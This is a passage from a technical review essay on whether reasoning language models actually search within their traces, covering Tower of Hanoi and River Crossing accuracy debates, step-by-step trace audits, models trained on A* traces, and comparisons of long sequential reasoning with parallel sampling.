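One objection is that the full answer may not fit within the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so n disks need about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. The limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, which need 40,950, but not for 13. Most models had collapsed before nine disks, which need only 5,110. Lawsen acknowledges that these failures came well below the limit and argues that the models cut their answers short rather than running out of tokens. In someone else's replication, for instance, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

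Stopping early could explain the shorter traces but not the illegal moves, since a list that is merely cut short contains none. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues note that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50 of 255. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves. Their programs were usually correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the standard algorithm, which fits the idea that their failures came from carrying out its steps. But the test is weak evidence about search, because writing a textbook program from memory doesn't require any.

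The objection about River Crossing invalidates part of the data. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues tested six or more pairs with such a boat and counted every answer as a failure. Their revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, so removing the larger puzzles does not change where accuracy collapses.

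The correction matters more for reasoning length, because a short trace on an impossible puzzle may mean that the model correctly recognized that there is no solution. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that token use closely followed whether a model appeared to consider a puzzle solvable. Falling effort may therefore reflect a decision to give up. A search that always uses its whole budget would not behave this way, but a search that stops when success looks unlikely could. Such a stopping rule would be a poor one on solvable puzzles, where the models stopped with most of their budget left.

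### How sudden a collapse should be

Later tests have also found sharp drops in accuracy. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that most open-weight models did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Beyond a threshold that varied with the task, accuracy often fell by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably improve it.

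Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model really follows an algorithm, and abruptly if it relies on learned patterns. Their own formula for Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^(2ⁿ − 1).

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required, so accuracy can also collapse within a few added disks for a solver that follows the right algorithm but occasionally makes a mistake.

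| Disks | Moves | Accuracy, 1% error per move | Accuracy, 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Below 0.01% | 36% |

The accuracy of a perfect search with a fixed budget also collapses as depth increases. With three options per step and enough tokens to try 243 endpoints, the search always succeeds at depth 5, but only 33% of the time at depth 6, 11% at depth 7 and 4% at depth 8. We therefore can't tell from a sudden drop in accuracy whether a model is searching, executing a procedure or relying on learned patterns.

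Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell too steeply to be explained by a constant error rate per move. It was nearly perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. If it had solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles and had the same chance of error on every move, it would have solved about 66% of the eight-disk ones. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Its errors must therefore have become more frequent on larger puzzles, perhaps because it switched to a different method or tried to abbreviate its answer.

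Randomness in choosing tokens is not the main cause. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal sampling.

### Reasoning length on puzzles that newer models fail

If models shorten their reasoning whenever a puzzle becomes too hard, newer models should do so too. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, including Tents, at four levels of difficulty. The table gives accuracy and average output length in tokens.

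| Level | GPT-5 | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,257 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 77.1%, 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 69.5%, 10,180 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 56.2%, 29,714 |
| Normal | 58.1%, 17,274 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 41.0%, 43,751 |
| Hard | 5.7%, 19,862 | 0.0%, 23,609 | 0.0%, 36,787 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

From the normal to the hard level, accuracy collapsed for all four models, while average length rose. It rose by 36% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 40% for Kimi K2, as it would in a search that continues without finding a solution. The smaller rises for GPT-5 (15%) and Qwen3 (2%) look more like o1-preview's plateau. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may solve more of the hard puzzles.

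The four models attempted the same puzzles, so differences in the search required can't explain why Kimi K2 wrote three times as much as GPT-5 on the hard ones. How long a model continues when it is failing probably depends partly on its training. Berdoz and colleagues also found that, among the open-weight models, longer traces contained more verification relative to the reasoning that led to the solution, so some of the extra length on harder puzzles may be repeated checking of the same candidate. The averages could also hide shorter traces on some of the 21 puzzles. The grids get larger from one level to the next, so part of the growth may again come from having more cells to fill.

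## Reasoning traces checked step by step against search algorithms

Accuracy and length are only indirect evidence of what happens inside a trace. On a puzzle with exact rules, a program can check each move a model writes down, so researchers can look directly for skipped branches and repeated candidates. They have found many of both in traces that otherwise look much like searches.

### Marks of a systematic search

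*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets three conditions for a systematic search. Every move must be legal (validity), the trace must reach a goal (effectiveness), and every state in the trace must help to reach a goal or to rule out an alternative (necessity). The paper calls a search "wandering" if it breaks any of these conditions.

These conditions are strict. A thorough search fails the effectiveness condition if it runs out of tokens just before reaching the solution, and a model fails the necessity condition if it checks a calculation twice, even though rechecking is sensible for a solver that makes mistakes.

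The researchers tested six models, from an 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, on eight tasks with known algorithms. Some tasks need exploration, such as listing every distinct order of a list with repeated numbers. Others, such as counting a letter in a string, need only careful execution. The prompt told the model to end with a log of its moves in a fixed notation, which a program could compare with the correct sequence. The main search failures were:

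- **Skipped branches:** the model stops early or leaves out part of the search space.
- **Wrong backtracking:** it goes back to an earlier choice but restores the wrong partial solution.
- **Revisited states:** it tries a candidate that has already failed.
- **Loops:** it repeats the same few steps until its tokens run out.

Models also made illegal moves, miscalculated, used outdated information and gave conclusions that did not match their own traces.

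In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, and once with the numbers reordered, but still found a solution. QwQ-32B alternated between two equivalent expressions 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Neither could work, because both multiplied 12 by 13 − 8/2 and then needed a fifth number to divide by.

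Revisits reduce accuracy far less than loops do. As with the memoryless search, a model that forgets which candidates failed needs roughly twice the budget, but a model stuck in a loop produces no new candidates, so its accuracy curve goes flat.

A model can also skip a branch and never return to it. The 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model had to find the largest number in every run of five consecutive numbers in a list of 30. It miscounted the list as 29 numbers, so it examined 25 runs instead of 26. It then counted its results, found the 25 it expected and stopped. More checks based on the same wrong count would not have caught the error.

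Lu and colleagues measured how much of the search space models cover on only one task, listing the distinct orderings of a group of numbers. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. Output limits may explain part of this decline. The example in the prompt takes 18 lines to log three orderings. At ten tokens per line, the three smallest models' limit of 32,768 tokens would fit about 500 orderings, while seven different numbers have 5,040.

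The program also read the log in the final answer, not the reasoning trace. In another 24 game, Sonnet 3.7 tried many candidates but listed only a few when it had to summarize its attempts. The search may therefore have included branches that are missing from the log.

### What skipped branches do to accuracy

To show how skipped branches add up, Lu and colleagues imagine a tree with two options at each step, depth d, and m solutions among its 2ᵈ endpoints. At each choice, the solver overlooks one of the options with probability p and never returns to it. With q = 1 − p, their formula is

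success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

To reach a given solution, the solver must keep the right option at every choice. The paper counts d − 1 such choices, so the probability of reaching that solution is q^(d−1). A tree with 2ᵈ endpoints actually has d choices on each path, but this changes the result only slightly. The solver fails if it misses all m solutions.

Suppose q is 0.95 and there is one solution. The solver then succeeds 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time at depth 5 and 0.95²⁹ = 23% of the time at depth 30. The last column of the table changes one assumption, discussed below.

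| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions | One solution, option overlooked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% | 62% |
| 30 | 23% | 92% | 48% |
| 60 | 5% | 39% | 22% |

With ten solutions, the solver looks almost perfect down to depth 20, so a benchmark of shallow problems would not reveal its fault. The formula also contains no token budget. Once the solver has explored every branch it kept, accuracy stays at a ceiling below 100% however many more tokens it uses. When it fails this way, the right answer never appears in the trace. A faulty check can also produce a ceiling, but then the right answer may appear in the trace and the solver still chooses a wrong one.

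Whether there is a ceiling, and how low it is, depends on several assumptions. The formula counts every omission as a loss of the needed option. If the solver overlooks one of the two options at random, only half of its omissions lose the needed one, so the chance of keeping it is 0.975, as in the last column. A solver with good judgment would lose it even less often, and its omissions would save tokens.

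The formula also assumes that the solver finds or misses each solution independently, but real solutions often share part of a path. If all ten solutions at depth 30 share their first 20 choices, success cannot exceed 0.95²⁰ = 36%, compared with the 92% in the table.

The ceiling holds only if the solver never returns to the branches it missed. If it starts again and misses different branches, it has another chance to find the solution. With ten independent passes, each with a 23% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. More tokens would then raise accuracy, unless every pass repeats the same omission, as might happen with the miscounted list.

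Lu and colleagues assume a budget of more than d × 2ᵈ steps, which is about 32 billion at depth 30 and far more than any reasoning trace contains. If a problem has only one solution at that depth, a perfect search with 10,000 tries and no idea where to look would find it about 0.001% of the time. Accuracy on deep problems therefore depends mostly on how well a model guesses which branches to try first. Skipped branches limit accuracy mainly when the tree is small enough to search completely.

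### Models trained on the traces of A*

For an ordinary reasoning model, nobody knows which algorithm its trace should follow, if any. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on the traces of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it can reach but has not yet explored. At each step it explores the cell with the lowest value of

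f = g + h,

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. It then adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and it stops when it explores the goal.

The models had about 380 million parameters, and each was trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Every maze came with a log of A*'s operations and the path A* found. The number of operations measures how much search a maze requires, so the researchers could compare it with the length of the model's trace.

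One model was trained on mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same kind, its traces were longer where A* needed more operations, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ordinary correlation was 0.40, perhaps because some traces were far too long, which affects the rank correlation less. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, which were not in its training data, both correlations were 0.02.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, gave a model trained in this way 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. A* finishes the paper's example grid in 25 operations. The model solved 5 of the 100, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. They conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data, not how much computation it needs.

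This conclusion goes further than the experiments support. The model solved none of the mazes with scattered walls and almost none of the open grids, so the results mainly show that trace length means little when a model fails. They don't show whether trace length increases with difficulty on unfamiliar problems that a model can solve. Mazes from Kruskal's algorithm, another generator of loop-free mazes, would be a better test, since the model never trained on them and still solved 83%.

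### Search traces that do not search

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a program that replays the traces and rejects any that contain an operation A* could not have performed. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, 98% of right answers on similar mazes followed a valid trace. For a second model, trained and tested on scattered-wall mazes, the figure was 81%.

Traces were valid less often when problems required longer searches than those in training, whereas a model that had fully learned A* would have kept producing valid ones. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes needing traces of that length, and 88% of its right answers had valid traces. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16%, and 52% of its right answers had valid traces.

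The researchers then trained models on mismatched examples, in which the path was right but the trace came from a different maze. On loop-free mazes, a model trained without traces solved 10%, one trained with correct traces solved 80%, and one trained with mismatched traces solved 83%. On scattered-wall mazes, the model trained with mismatched traces solved 89%, compared with 56% for the one trained with correct traces.

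A trace can therefore look like a search and raise accuracy even when the search it describes is irrelevant to the problem. The model may be working out the path in its internal activations while it writes the trace, though the experiment does not show how it finds the path. So a gain in accuracy from writing a trace is only weak evidence that the search takes place in the text.

Rewarding right answers with reinforcement learning did not reliably improve trace validity. The scattered-wall model went from solving 56% of mazes to 89%, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. In the loop-free model, validity stayed at about 98%.

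These are small models with a narrow task, and the reinforcement learning used only 10,000 mazes per model. The researchers report largely consistent results from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same kinds of examples, but that model was also trained by imitation. The maze experiments cannot test whether large-scale reinforcement learning across many kinds of problems would favour traces that keep track of the problem. It might, because a fixed habit learned from one type of maze would earn few rewards on other problems.

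### The case that advanced models search in context

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that the most capable models search within a single trace. They begin by noting that textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts. A model can learn simple algebra from such solutions because a person would find the steps in the order they are written, but people don't find the solutions to hard problems in that order.

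Xiang and colleagues use the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point after another. The solution takes a few sentences and uses no advanced theory, but only a handful of more than 600 participants found it. The solution starts with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, and the reason for this choice becomes clear only later. A model trained only on finished proofs would have to produce that first step without the exploration that led to it. Xiang and colleagues call this exploration "Meta Chain-of-Thought" and argue that o1 writes it out.

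Researchers compared traces from several models on one mathematics problem. o1's trace jumped abruptly between ideas, returned to earlier points and repeated steps. It resembled artificial traces that the researchers had made by running a tree search with Gemini 1.5 and writing out the visited steps in order. DeepSeek R1's trace flowed more smoothly and contained more checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ tended to attempt a whole solution and then start again from the beginning, which is closer to repeated revision than to a tree search.

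Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that o1's training included written-out searches and that its output resembles them. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. The evidence for even their hypothesis is thin, since it consists of successful traces for a single problem. Resemblance to a search also proves little, because the mismatched maze models produced A*-style text that had nothing to do with the maze they were given.

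This reading conflicts most directly with that of Lu and colleagues over repetition, which they count as a failure. Xiang and colleagues expect repetition from a tree search, because branches from the same point can be worded differently but mean nearly the same thing. The two readings predict different next steps. A search goes back to an earlier point to try a new option, whereas Sonnet 3.7 in the 24 game went back to a sum that had already failed. Counting how often a return leads to a new candidate would help settle which reading is right, but it requires full traces and many problems.

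### Trace audits from 2026

More recent audits rebuild the structure of a trace automatically. Berdoz and colleagues did this for the three open-weight models in their grid-puzzle experiment. GPT-5.2 extracted claims from each trace, such as the content of a particular cell, and a smaller model linked each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The links are less reliable than these checks, since a manual review of 200 links found 75.5% fully correct.

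For solved puzzles, they measured how concentrated the reasoning was on the solution:

efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C).

V is the number of claims in the trace, C is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the reasoning's flow through the claims, which is higher when the flow is more spread out. Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. Efficiency is 0 if the flow is spread evenly over all 100 claims and 1 if it is spread evenly over 10.

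Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle twice, once with a focused chain of deductions and once with a diffuse one, and both runs would count the same in an accuracy curve. When models failed a Tents puzzle, their efficiency was less than half what it was when they solved one, and their first wrong claim came earlier.

Even a flawless backtracking search would score low on a hard puzzle, because most of its claims would concern branches that failed, so a low score alone does not mean that a model is wandering. The early wrong claims are better evidence of a fault, since later steps that rely on a false claim can rule out the right solution, as happened in the long zebra-puzzle trace.

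*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from the reasoning traces of models playing a board game. Every model considered more first moves of its own than replies by the opponent, and most models looked at few positions beyond the opponent's reply. If longer traces mostly add first moves, they will help little in positions where the benefit of the right move appears only several turns later. In the Sudoku and zebra-puzzle traces that Yang and colleagues classified, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mix of search activities changed little as solver conflicts rose.

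*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined when models backtrack, using 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. Wrong traces contained more revisions than right ones at the same relative point, and more late bursts of closely spaced revisions. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. A model that circles among failed ideas would be expected to produce late bursts, but so would a sound search that has not yet found a solution. More of the wrong traces also come from harder problems.

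The strongest commercial models are also harder to audit because their traces are available only as summaries. *TsuGO* (2026) rebuilds search trees from traces on Go problems in which one side must save or capture a group of stones. It records the candidate moves, how deeply the model explores each one, and when it returns to a candidate it had left. For closed models it uses the summaries, which still show candidates and changes of direction, but the size of the resulting trees is not comparable with that of trees from full traces. A summary may also leave out repeated attempts, which could make a wandering model look systematic.

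## One long attempt against many short ones

An ideal search that records its failures should use a token budget at least as well as independent restarts, unless some of its runs get stuck for a very long time. In experiments, parallel sampling usually does better than prompting a model for another answer after it has finished one, but a longer attempt does better when a problem takes more dependent steps than a short attempt can complete.

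### Revisions before reasoning models

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early comparison, made shortly before o1 appeared. Language models at the time rarely improved their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct them, so the researchers trained a model to revise. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, preferably one similar to the wrong answers.

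The model's accuracy rose gradually over a chain of revisions, even past the four it had trained on. But the model also turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, because its training data had never included a right answer that needed no revision. The researchers so picked the final answer from the whole chain, using a vote or a learned scoring model. With this selection, revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers.

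The best split between revisions and independent attempts depended on difficulty. With 128 answers per question, a single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and independent attempts worked best on harder ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that independent attempts can try entirely different methods, whereas revision improves an answer that is already close. When they chose the split by difficulty, 64 answers could do better than 256 independent ones.

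### Eight answers in a row or eight at once

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3, R1-distilled and Gemini 2.5 models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

In the parallel condition, a model answered each question several times independently. On AIME, the final answer was chosen by vote. On the programming problems, it was the program that passed the most tests, including both the problem's public examples and tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sequential condition, the model was given a prompt such as "Please re-answer" after each answer, for up to eight rounds, and its last answer counted. It saw either all its earlier solutions or only the latest one.

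These are repeated answers, not one uninterrupted trace. Between rounds, the software dropped the earlier reasoning or, for Gemini, could keep a summary of it. The model therefore had a record of the solutions it had submitted but little or no record of the candidates it had rejected. The results are better evidence about asking a model to try again than about letting it reason for longer the first time.

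Parallel sampling did better than sequential chains on both benchmarks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash its advantage was largest on hard programming problems. Within the chains, models did slightly better on AIME when they were given only their latest solution than when they were given all their solutions so far. On the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve over the rounds when it was given its full history. Asking a model to find problems in its previous answer worked less well on AIME than asking it to answer again.

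Gu and colleagues compared parallel sampling with chains at equal numbers of answers. This favours parallel sampling, because models used fewer reasoning tokens in later rounds of a chain. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared the two methods at equal numbers of tokens. For QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, independent answers still raised coverage much more than repeated self-revision did.

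### Why the chains fell behind

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that parallel sampling does better only because it can choose among all its answers, so they applied the same selection rules to the chains. On AIME, voting smoothed the chains' accuracy curve but did not raise it. On the programming problems, selection narrowed the gap, because some chains had started with a correct program and later broken it. But even with a perfect check, the chains had found correct answers to fewer problems than parallel sampling, so poor selection could not be the whole cause.

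Long inputs probably don't explain why chains did worse than parallel sampling. The researchers placed unrelated code files before each programming question and sampled independent answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy was 62.2% with no added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. In both cases, at least one of eight programs was correct on 77.8% of problems. Chains that showed only the latest solution also had short inputs, and they still did worse than parallel sampling.

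The remaining possibility was a lack of exploration. With several earlier solutions in view, models sometimes reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, although nothing limited them. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B had to count triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In its seventh and eighth solutions, it falsely assumed that the sums are spread evenly over all remainders, and both times it answered 147 instead of 735. On a programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted an identical program in rounds five, seven and eight, even though it kept receiving an error message from the same failed test.

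To measure repetition, Gu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Solutions to the same problem are always fairly similar, so the differences in similarity look small.

| Model and task | Independent answers | Chain, latest solution shown | Chain, all solutions shown |
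|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B, programming | 0.854 | 0.947 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

The later candidates in these chains resemble each other more than independent ones do. A search that remembers its failures should show the opposite, because it would avoid repeating them. The averages include right answers, which are worth repeating, but the chains also solved fewer problems under a perfect check, so some of the repetition must have been of wrong answers. The models seem to use earlier solutions more as templates than as things to avoid.

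A simple calculation shows the cost of copying. Suppose a fresh attempt is right with probability q. In each later round, the model copies its last answer with probability c and otherwise makes a fresh attempt. The chance of at least one right answer in k rounds is

1 − (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − c) × q)ᵏ⁻¹.

If each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of being correct (q = 20%), the chance of at least one correct answer in eight rounds is 83% for a model that never copies its earlier answers, 62% for one that copies half the time and 31% for one that copies 90% of the time. A record of earlier answers is therefore worse than no record if it encourages copying.

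Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its previous solutions in view when it made a single new attempt at a programming problem, but worse when it made several new attempts with a perfect check to select among them. Seeing the earlier solutions improved the average attempt but made the attempts less varied.

Better feedback also helped. When the researchers gave the chains error messages from all the tests, including the hidden ones that decide whether a program is right, the chains caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that unreliable checking is part of the problem. But an error message also shows which input made the program fail, so it helps more than a check that only accepts or rejects.

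### Chains that get stuck

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon longer chains of answers stop exploring. They grouped similar solutions and looked for what they call attractors, sets of solutions that a chain has less than a 10% chance of leaving at each step. They tested three ways of building chains with three models on three sets of problems. On average, 53.8% of the chains entered an attractor within their first four steps.

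Getting stuck does no harm if the answer is right. To estimate the harm, the researchers compared pairs of chains that had both ended in attractors, with the same model and question in each pair. In 15.4% of pairs, one chain was stuck among only wrong answers while the other had reached an attractor that contained a right one, so the first chain had missed an answer that the model could find.

To remedy this, the software randomly chose gpt-oss-120b or one of two weaker models to write the next answer at each step. This lowered the share of chains that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points compared with gpt-oss-120b alone. The mixed chains also found right answers to a larger share of problems than parallel sampling with the same number of answers, by 3.3 percentage points.

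Switching models can free a stuck chain while keeping the record, which a restart discards. The gain over parallel sampling suggests that the record is useful once the chain stops copying it. But simple mixing did not improve the final answer, because the chains also abandoned right answers more often. An adjusted version that balanced the mixture against the strongest model raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on a set of olympiad questions. Rance and colleagues counted each long reasoning trace as a single step, so they did not test whether reasoning gets stuck within a trace.

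### Problems that need a long attempt

Longer reasoning has a clearer advantage when a model has not yet finished its first answer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) used budget forcing to vary the reasoning of s1.1-32B, a successor to s1, between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens on MATH-500. For the same number of tokens, longer reasoning was more accurate than a vote among attempts of fixed length. But the voting attempts ran in parallel and reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

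*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that the advantage of one long attempt over many short ones can be exponential on certain graph problems. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. The model receives a shuffled list of links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is connected to the start. A random guess is right half the time.

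In the simplest case, the graph consists of two separate paths, each L links long. The proof assumes that each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of only one point. L − 1 steps are then always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, accuracy is exactly 50%. Taking a majority vote over many such short attempts doesn't help, because each one is no better than a random guess.

Their second graph is a series of junctions, with two routes from each one to the next, one twice as long as the other. The model can't tell which is shorter until it has followed them. Suppose there are 20 such stages, each shorter route is l steps long, and the model picks a route at random each time and never turns back. A budget of 25l steps is enough only if it picks the longer route at most five times, which happens in 2.1% of attempts. A budget of 35l steps is enough in 99.4% of attempts. It would take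 about 245 attempts with the smaller budget to match one attempt with the larger. With 40 stages and twice the budgets, it would take about 7,200.

The researchers also trained small models on graphs of this type with five stages and added dead ends. A model trained on traces of depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before backtracking, found a valid route every time. A model trained only on shortest routes never did, because it could not recover from a wrong turn. For the same total number of tokens, the first model always did better with longer traces than with more traces. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, including s1, showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting helped only after that point.

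Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their claim to these problems and note that parallel sampling becomes the better use of tokens once each attempt is long enough. The assumption of looking up one point at a time simplifies how language models work. The graph with two paths requires no search, because a model only has to follow one path to its end.

### Backtracking on Countdown and Sudoku

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on two puzzles that do require choices. One was Countdown, which is the 24 game with a target that changes from puzzle to puzzle. The other was Sudoku, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start.

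For each puzzle, the researchers trained a small backtracking model on the full traces of a depth-first search, including its mistakes, and a small direct model on the solutions alone. The backtracking model wrote one long trace, while the direct model made many independent attempts, from which a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. Both models had the same amount of computation. This limits long traces more than matching the number of tokens would, because each new token takes more computation as the text before it grows.

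| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a solution | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Puzzles that the search used for training could solve | 57% | 98% |
| Better model | Direct, with parallel attempts | Backtracking |

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A direct model has to get every step right in the same attempt, whereas a backtracking model can keep its correct steps and redo the wrong ones. If each step is right 80% of the time, a solver that notices each mistake immediately and repeats only that step needs d / 0.8 steps on average for a puzzle of depth d. A solver that notices a mistake only at the end and starts again needs d / 0.8ᵈ. These averages are 3.8 and 5.9 steps for a puzzle of depth 3, and 63 and about 3.5 million for one of depth 50.

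To test this explanation, the researchers made Countdown deeper by joining two games, so that the first four numbers had to produce a fifth given number before the player could continue. The direct model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the backtracking model's advantage at the larger of two model sizes but had no clear effect at the smaller.

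The joined game differs in more than depth, because the fifth number gives the solver an intermediate target and lets it detect a mistake halfway through. In ordinary Countdown, the solver usually can't detect a failure until the numbers run out. In Sudoku, a wrong digit can produce a contradiction long before the grid is full. Backtracking may therefore depend as much on early signs of failure as on depth.

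The training traces also limited the Countdown model. It copied a search that solved only 57% of puzzles, and larger versions did no better. Some of the written search was unnecessary. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the traces, the model had to work that step out without writing it down, and it performed about as well as the direct model.

Reinforcement learning affected the two Countdown models differently. The backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the search it had copied, and still improved with longer traces. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones hardly helped. Further training of the same models can therefore change the result of a comparison between long and parallel attempts.

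### Training a model to keep exploring

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model whose accuracy would keep rising beyond the longest traces it had seen in training. They tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and found that raising the token cap from 16,000 to 32,000 improved accuracy almost not at all.

Their theory uses the memoryless search model described earlier, in which each of k attempts fails with probability p. Training can make each attempt more likely to succeed (lower p) or make the model try more times (higher k). More attempts help only if the model can check answers more reliably than it can produce them.

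In tests on Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could check an equation more easily than find one. After training on short traces, it kept improving as its reasoning grew to 8 to 16 times the training length. The model was poor at checking multiplication of long numbers, and there a 16-fold increase in length raised accuracy by at most two points. After extra training on traces that contained checks, longer reasoning helped with multiplication too. This is good evidence that the gains from longer reasoning depend on the model checking its work.

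Reinforcement learning increases k by penalizing wrong answers. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of every token in it, including the token that ended it. The model becomes less likely to stop at that point and more likely to make another check or attempt. When the researchers removed this penalty, the Countdown model's traces stopped growing and it made fewer distinct attempts. Imitation has no such penalty because it only makes the example traces more likely.

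When trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens, the model learned to stop early, and its accuracy did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The final recipe trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 and then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and it continued to improve up to a cap of 32,000. Letting the model run also worked better than adding "Wait".

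The 8.3-point improvement is about two and a half problems out of 30. The gain above 16,000 tokens must come from traces still running at that length, so it is weak evidence of search, as are other rising curves under a cap. The Countdown results are stronger evidence because the researchers could count the distinct equations the model tried.

Reasoning Cache, a 2026 method that shares three authors with the earlier e3, extends reasoning by having a model repeatedly summarize its work and answer again from the summary. Rance and colleagues tested it as one of three methods, but without its special training. With gpt-oss-120b, between 23% and 50% of the chains of answers and summaries got stuck within four steps, depending on the problem set. They did not test whether the training would have kept the model exploring.

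## Olympiad proofs: predicting long runs from short ones

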